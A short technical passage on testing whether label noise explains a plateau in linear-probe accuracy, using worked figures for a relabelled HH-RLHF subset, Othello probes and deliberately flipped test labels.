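If relabelling everything costs too much, a subset can still test whether label noise explains a plateau. For HH-RLHF, ten new crowdworkers could each label the same 1,000 comparisons. Suppose their labels confirm the concentrated case, in which 26% of the comparisons have clear answers and the rest split evenly. A probe with 61.5% overall accuracy would then need about 94% accuracy on the clear comparisons. With only 75% on those, its overall accuracy would be about 56.5%. A large shortfall on the clear comparisons would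 therefore suggest that the network or the probe is limiting accuracy.

Synthetic tasks avoid label noise because the researcher knows the correct answers. In Othello, the moves determine the colour of every disc, so label noise can't explain why the linear black-and-white probes stayed at 75% to 80%. A researcher can also flip a known share of clean test labels at random and check that the score falls as the formula for wrong labels predicts. With 10% flipped, a score of 98% should drop to 88.4%, and a score of 77% to 71.6%.
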